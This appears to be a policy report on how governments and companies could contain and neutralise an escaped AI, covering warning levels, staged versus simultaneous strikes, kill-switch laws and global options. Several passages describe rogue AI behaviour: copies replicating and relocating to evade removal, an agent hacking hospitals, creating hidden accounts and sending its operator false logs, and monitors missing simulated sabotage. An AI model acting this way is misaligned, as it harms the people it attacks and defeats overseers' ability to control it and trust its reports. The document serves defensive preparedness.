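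- Level 5: control has broken down, corrections do not work, and harm is occurring on a large scale.

In the Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* (2026), Ritika Verma, one of the framework's creators, distinguishes Level 3 from Level 4 by whether people can still reverse the situation. They can at Level 3, but at Level 4 they may be starting to lose that ability.

The levels could help a government decide when to tighten rules or prepare a response, but they are less suited to timing a strike on a particular AI. They mostly describe how common a problem has become, and the framework assumes that loss of control will probably develop gradually. A single AI could escape while incidents were still rare, so defenders who waited for the widespread incidents of Level 4 might miss the chance to act early.

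Real incidents may not fit one level either. The July attack on Hugging Face started in a controlled test, which suggests Level 1, but it harmed a real company, which suggests Level 4. A government that wants to act quickly would do better to tie specific responses to specific events. For example, it could require cloud companies to isolate any machine where they find an AI model's stolen weights, whatever the general warning level.

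### Partial strikes that buy time

A strike that cannot stop the AI may still be right if it delays the AI long enough for defenders to finish a specific task. Suppose the AI keeps taking over computers through a flaw in widely used software, and the manufacturer needs three weeks to distribute a fix. If the network doubles every two weeks, removing 75 per cent of it sets it back four weeks. The fix then arrives before the network has regained its old size, and slows its growth. If the fix takes six months, a single strike achieves much less.

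A strike to gain time for mapping the AI's copies can defeat its own purpose, because the surviving copies may move and leave the map out of date. The time is more useful for work that does not depend on watching the AI, such as switching hospitals to backup systems, obtaining court orders in other countries or testing an input meant to disable the AI on the developer's own copy. Ordinary methods are also preferable at this stage because they let defenders save their secret method for later. If a cloud company closes an account because the payment card was stolen, for example, the AI learns little that it did not already know.

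Stuxnet, a computer worm that sabotaged Iran's nuclear enrichment plant at Natanz, was a partial strike of this kind. It temporarily disabled about 1,000 of the plant's 5,000 centrifuges. Axelrod and Iliev estimate that this delayed the programme by about six months, and in 2014 they thought it was too early to say how much the delay had helped.

Serious harm can justify a strike even without such a plan. If some of the AI's machines are attacking a hospital, defenders should stop the attack immediately, even though the AI may learn from their response. They may be able to limit what it learns by disconnecting the hospital's systems instead of the attacking machines, if the hospital can care for its patients without those systems.

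## How to coordinate a response across companies and countries

An AI may still be able to recover after investigators find 99 per cent of its copies. Suppose they have a 99 per cent chance of finding each copy, independently of the others. Their chance of finding every copy is then 0.99 raised to the power of the number of copies, which is about 90 per cent for 10 copies, 37 per cent for 100 and 0.004 per cent for 1,000. To have a 90 per cent chance of finding all 1,000, they would need a 99.99 per cent chance of finding each one.

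In practice, the chances of finding each copy are unlikely to be independent. If every copy runs the same unusual software, a single test for that software may find all of them or none. If the test has a 99 per cent chance of working, investigators have a 99 per cent chance of finding every copy, however many there are.

The odds can also be worse than the formula suggests if some copies are harder to find than others. Suppose the investigators are certain to find 98 of 100 copies but have only an even chance of finding each of the other two, which are in private data centres. The average chance per copy is still 99 per cent, but the chance of finding them all drops from 37 to 25 per cent. If they are certain to find 99 copies and the last is in a country that allows no searches, the average is still 99 per cent, but the chance of finding them all is zero. Copies may also warn each other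 when one disappears, which could make the rest harder to find.

Missing a few copies does not always matter. If a search has an independent 99 per cent chance of eliminating each of 1,000 copies, about 10 would survive on average, and more than 20 would be very unlikely. If the AI needs 50 copies working together to do serious harm, the search has stopped it for now, but any survivor could later make more copies.

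### Containment and neutralisation

This is why Gruetzemacher treats containing an AI and getting rid of it as separate jobs. Containment targets what an AI needs to operate around the world: data centres, networks, robots, factories and electricity. He lists them roughly in order of how much shutting each one down would harm people.

The authorities have to neutralise the threat before they lift containment, or it will return at nearly its old strength. Suppose they disconnect 1,000 infected machines, clean 990 and reconnect them all. If the 10 remaining copies of the AI double every week, there will be 1,000 again in less than seven weeks, and the AI will now have information about how the authorities respond.

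After an accident, neutralisation may only require disabling whatever let the AI systems trigger one another. Gruetzemacher suggests restarting data centres in a restricted "safe mode" while engineers check them. A hostile AI is much harder to clear because it may hide or deceive the people looking for it. The surest method he describes is to keep some containment measures in place indefinitely, for instance by restoring electricity but leaving networks and consumer devices disconnected until new equipment replaces them. He doubts any government would do this unless the damage was already close to threatening human survival.

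Containment therefore has to last as long as the search does, and it harms people the whole time. Stocks of food and medicine would let a government sustain it longer. Gruetzemacher adds that leaders are more likely to order drastic measures if they know the population can survive them.

### Escalating in steps

Gruetzemacher describes three classes of response, and against a hostile AI he would escalate through them one step at a time, from isolating single systems to cutting electricity. This could repeat the main mistake of partial action, because each step gives the AI warning of the next.

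Suppose four cloud companies each host 40 of an AI's machines. If all four act in the same hour, they remove all 160. If they act one at a time on successive days, and each night the AI moves half of its machines at each remaining company to places nobody knows about, the companies remove 40, 20, 10 and 5, for a total of 75, and the AI keeps the other 85.

Gruetzemacher's first reason for escalating in steps is that a measure is justified only when the incident does roughly as much damage as the measure would, so few incidents would justify cutting electricity. His second reason is that each step needs approval from more senior officials than the one before, up to the highest political authority.

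These are good reasons to escalate the measures gradually, but the companies can still act at the same time. Within the same hour, all four could isolate the machines they know about, which is a mild measure with wide coverage. If that fails, they could shut down whole data centres together. The authorities can also prepare the next step, including its legal orders, before they take the current one, so that the AI has hours rather than weeks to react.

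A response may also have to expand from one data centre straight to many. Gruetzemacher thinks an incident too big for one data centre would probably involve many, and only rarely two or three. A plan that adds one data centre at a time would therefore suit few real emergencies.

### What one country could do alone

If coordination is so difficult, a powerful country might prefer to act alone. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examined three methods the United States might be able to use worldwide, at short notice and without asking anyone's permission.

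The most violent option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth, producing electromagnetic pulses that can burn out electronics on the ground. But each pulse is strong only over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take roughly 150 explosions, with pauses between them for the atmosphere to recover. A windowless building with metal siding also cuts the pulse to about a tenth of its strength, and large data centres may offer similar protection. The attack could therefore spare many of the AI's machines while wrecking the power grids and telephone networks that people need to fight it. Other nuclear powers would probably mistake the attack for a first strike and retaliate.

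Shutting down the internet would kill fewer people immediately, but nobody has a switch that does it. Vermeer considers three approaches:

- The largest network operators could stop announcing the routes that carry traffic between networks. This would make most of the internet unreachable, but most of these operators are probably outside the United States, and a capable AI might set up other routes.
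- The 12 organisations that run the root servers, which sit at the top of the domain name system, could switch them off. Nine have their headquarters in the United States. Most lookups would probably fail after about a day, but an AI could keep using numerical addresses, which do not need the system.
- Engineers could disconnect the exchange points where networks meet and the cables under the sea. Disabling the 10 to 20 biggest exchange points and key groups of cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But there are more than 1,000 exchange points, as well as satellites and private links.

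Each method would slow the AI's spread without removing it from the machines it already occupies. People would then have to organise the clean-up without the internet, while hospitals, banks and power companies struggled to operate.

The third option is to release specialised AI against the hostile AI. "Digital vermin" would copy themselves onto computers and use up the processing power that the hostile AI needs. A "hunter/killer" AI would search for copies of the hostile AI and delete them. It could run on whole data centres, while its opponent might have only the computing power it could steal. But it might need nearly as much freedom as the AI it was chasing, and its makers could lose control of it too. Vermeer considers these tools more promising than the other two options, though still highly speculative. Gruetzemacher would use them mainly for neutralisation, since they do not immediately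 cut off what an AI needs to run.

Vermeer did not examine narrower measures, such as cutting the power to selected data centres. The study is therefore a strong argument against relying on a single worldwide blow, but it does not show that targeted action fails. Vermeer concludes that planning with partners beforehand would allow quick local, regional and national responses.

### Who would have to act

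Even a shutdown inside one country involves many organisations. In *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026) conclude that if the United States decided tomorrow to stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity, neither federal nor state officials could do it quickly and legally. Unless companies acted voluntarily, the realistic route would be through the courts.

In one example, a firm licenses a model from a developer, adapts it into an agent for commercial hacking work and runs it on rented space in a data centre. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organisations, including hospitals, and creates accounts for itself that nobody has listed. It sends the firm false logs, so the firm sees nothing wrong. The developer may realise what is happening but has no control over the agent or the machines it runs on.

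The table is based on the sequence of responses that Colgan and colleagues describe. The row on payment firms comes from the Garantex case.

| Who | What they can do | Why it may fail |
|---|---|---|
| AI developer | Shut down the model and cancel its access | Copies are running on other companies' machines |
| Cloud company or data-centre operator | Disconnect accounts, machines or a whole site | The operator refuses or can't be reached, or the AI has hacked its systems |
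| Network operators | Cut a site's connections | They miss one connection |
| Payment firms and token issuers | Freeze accounts and some digital currencies | The AI holds bitcoin, which nobody can freeze |
| Electricity company | Cut the site's power | The site has backup power |
| Government | Order the others to act and ask other countries for help | Its legal powers are unclear or stop at the border |

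Cutting grid power may not stop an escaped AI, because data centres can run on backup power, as they did when they lost their grid connection in two recent events. Running a model also takes far less computing power than training one, so the places that could host an escaped AI are smaller, more numerous and harder to spot than those where developers train new models.

*AI Kill Switches* (Feldgoise, Chavez and Ji, 2026) points out that the organisation able to stop an AI may be neither its developer nor its owner. Before issuing an order, officials need to know where the incident is coming from, which measure would stop it with the least disruption, who controls that measure and how to reach them, and how to check that it worked. Most of the answers could be prepared in advance for the largest data centres, but few officials could work them out in an hour for a small one they had never heard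 of.

A response that needs many participants to act is likely to fail even if each is fairly reliable. If 30 companies have to act and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of doing so in time, the chance that all 30 do is 21 per cent.

### Countries and companies that refuse

A country can have a rational reason to stay out of a coordinated response. Suppose shutting down a data centre would cost its host country $50 million and prevent $1 billion of damage worldwide, including $20 million in the host country. The world would gain $950 million, but the host would lose $30 million. The host will probably refuse unless others offer at least $30 million, and arranging compensation during a crisis takes time.

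Suspicion may be a bigger obstacle than money. A government told by a rival to switch off its best data centres will wonder whether the AI is really there. One solution is to share the evidence and let the country's own engineers do the shutdown. But that requires showing a rival how the defenders find the AI, and officials might leak that information or the AI might intercept it. In the RAND exercise, participants who blamed a rogue AI wanted China's help quickly, but two governments that have never discussed the problem are unlikely to agree on a procedure in a week.

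Companies may hesitate to act for legal reasons. A cloud company that disconnects an innocent customer may be sued, and some domain registries refused to help against Conficker without a court order. A law protecting companies that act on official requests would remove much of this problem, but it would also make such requests easier for governments to misuse.

If a country still refuses, others can block its network traffic or cut cables. This may keep the AI from directing machines elsewhere, though satellites and private links may keep some routes open. Cutting the country off also leaves the copies inside it running and harms everyone who lives there. Gruetzemacher acknowledges that no nation could manage a major, widespread incident alone without violating other countries' sovereignty, and that his framework does not discuss how to obtain cooperation. This gap is serious because an AI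 that learns which countries refuse to help has a strong reason to move there.

### What can be agreed beforehand

The most useful thing for companies and countries to agree on is probably when an emergency begins. Somani, Friedman and colleagues (2025), in *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, found no clear threshold at which an incident should trigger an emergency response. Companies' safety policies also differ in how they raise the alarm. If one company treats an incident as an emergency and another treats it as routine, they will not act at the same time.

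Somani and colleagues want developers to write clear procedures for raising the alarm, rehearse them regularly and prepare containment measures they can use quickly. They say governments should consider making companies report incidents, protect employees who speak up and keep track of large computing resources. This division of work makes sense because developers see the first signs of trouble, but only governments can compel other companies to help.

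Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) reviews 130 works, draws 12 scenarios from them and divides loss of control into three degrees of severity. "Deviation" covers limited harm that falls short of a national emergency. "Bounded" loss of control is very damaging and hard, but still possible, to contain. "Strict" loss of control means human extinction. A coordinated response matters most for bounded loss of control, because strict loss of control would leave nobody to respond.

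Apollo Research also recommends giving each AI only the tools and permissions its task requires, and deciding beforehand which uses are too risky. If an agent cannot open cloud accounts or move money, defenders have fewer companies to contact when something goes wrong. These limits are most useful before an escape, because an AI that has stolen other people's passwords no longer depends on the permissions its developer gave it.

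Before a crisis, governments can decide who may issue a shutdown order, for how long and with what right of appeal. They can also draft the orders, arrange for a judge to be available at night, and agree with other governments on what evidence each would need.

A contact list takes little work to prepare, but it is easy to neglect. It should give a person and a deputy at each large data centre, network operator and payment firm, and a way to reach them that does not rely on the internet. It should also include foreign manufacturers, because participants in the RAND exercise noted that many of the robots they wanted to shut down might be imports. The participants also found they did not know which systems they could switch off separately or which infrastructure to disconnect first.

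Rehearsals show whether the plans work. Smith and colleagues designed their exercise to last two hours and require no preparation, so that governments could run it many times with different people. A discussion can reveal that nobody knows whom to call, but not whether the backup generators stop. Testing that requires disconnecting a real data centre, preferably with its customers' agreement.

Manual shutdown is the last resort if the AI has taken over the software that would carry out an order. Gruetzemacher proposes that all large power systems keep a physical off switch that nobody can disable remotely, and that restarting them require two people on site. Robots would need regular permission from a human-controlled system to keep working, and their hardware would check for it. In 2024, the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar check for AI chips, which would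 stop working without a valid operating licence, according to Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes*.

Such a licence could make coordination much easier, because whoever issued it could stop chips in places where the local operator would not help. But it would cover only chips with the mechanism, and countries with access to advanced chips would have to agree to build it in. They would also be giving the issuer power over their economies. And a hostile AI that controlled the licensing system could switch off the defenders' computers.

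### What existed in late 2026

By autumn 2026 the most developed arrangements were inside individual companies. After its agents attacked Hugging Face, OpenAI began requiring staff to pause an agent's activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alarm is false. The company says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. It is working towards fully automatic shutdown for severe cases, though the mechanism that failed in September shows this will need a lot of testing.

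Anthropic has concentrated on testing whether its monitors detect sabotage. Axios reports that in a test of 40 simulated attacks, each run ten times, the monitors caught 8 of the attacks in every run and never caught 20 others. The business software company Salesforce sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can stop anything from a single request to a customer's whole account. These tools can stop an agent while it depends on systems that the company or its customers control, but they help much less once it has copied itself elsewhere.

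In the United States, the legal powers were still mostly proposals. In July, Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the ability to slow, suspend or shut them down, according to Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). The bill would also let the Department of Homeland Security order a shutdown in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). It had not passed by 26 November, when Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reported that Lieu wanted Congress to approve it before the end of its session. California's governor had issued an executive order in September to advance the creation of an AI kill switch.

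Critics disagree about what these proposals lack. Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objects that it is still unclear who would order a shutdown, what it would switch off and when it would be justified. Colgan and colleagues think policymakers have concentrated too much on who decides and too little on how anyone would carry out the decision. Both problems need solving, but the problem of carrying out a shutdown is easier to overlook, because a law can put an official in charge without giving that official a way to find the right building.

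*The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a South Korean law that lets the authorities order a company to correct breaches of certain safety duties, which may imply that they can shut down its AI. The British government rejected calls for a kill switch in September, according to *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences* (Hale, 2026). At the international level, *The Law of Stop* lists the AI principles of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the safety commitments that AI companies made in Seoul in 2024. Neither is binding, so a government that needed another country's help with an escaped AI could cite them but could not use them to force anyone to switch off a machine.

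### If full coordination fails

Defenders may have to choose between acting with the partners they have and waiting for another to join. Suppose their coalition can switch off 70 of an AI's 100 machines today. With another country's help, it could switch off 90 per cent of the network, but persuading that country would take two weeks, and the network doubles every four weeks.

If the coalition acts now, 30 machines survive and grow to about 42 in two weeks. If it waits those two weeks, the network grows to 141 machines, and a strike that removes 90 per cent of them leaves 14. Waiting is better by this measure, provided the AI does little harm in the meantime and does not learn of the negotiations. But if the AI needs at least 50 machines to function, a strike today would stop it, so the coalition should not wait.

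A coalition that acts without everyone should concentrate on what the AI would find hardest to replace, probably powerful chips. If its members host most of the world's suitable data centres, they may be able to keep the AI small even if one country refuses to help. The members should all act in the same hour, and payment firms can freeze whatever money they can reach at the same time. The coalition should then watch for copies arriving in countries outside it, since moving there is the AI's most likely response.

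The members can also protect themselves without anyone else's permission, by taking the no-regret measures from the RAND exercise and tightening identity checks at cloud companies. These measures would still reduce the damage if the strike failed, and unlike the strike, they do not depend on finding every copy. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* similarly argues that off switches are most useful as part of a wider plan.

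The coalition should also plan to keep some restrictions for a long time, because it has at best contained the AI while copies survive in a country that refuses to cooperate. It could relax the measures that hurt the public most, such as network shutdowns, while keeping the checks on cloud customers and large payments. Meanwhile, it can keep negotiating with the country that refused, which may change its mind when the AI starts causing damage there.
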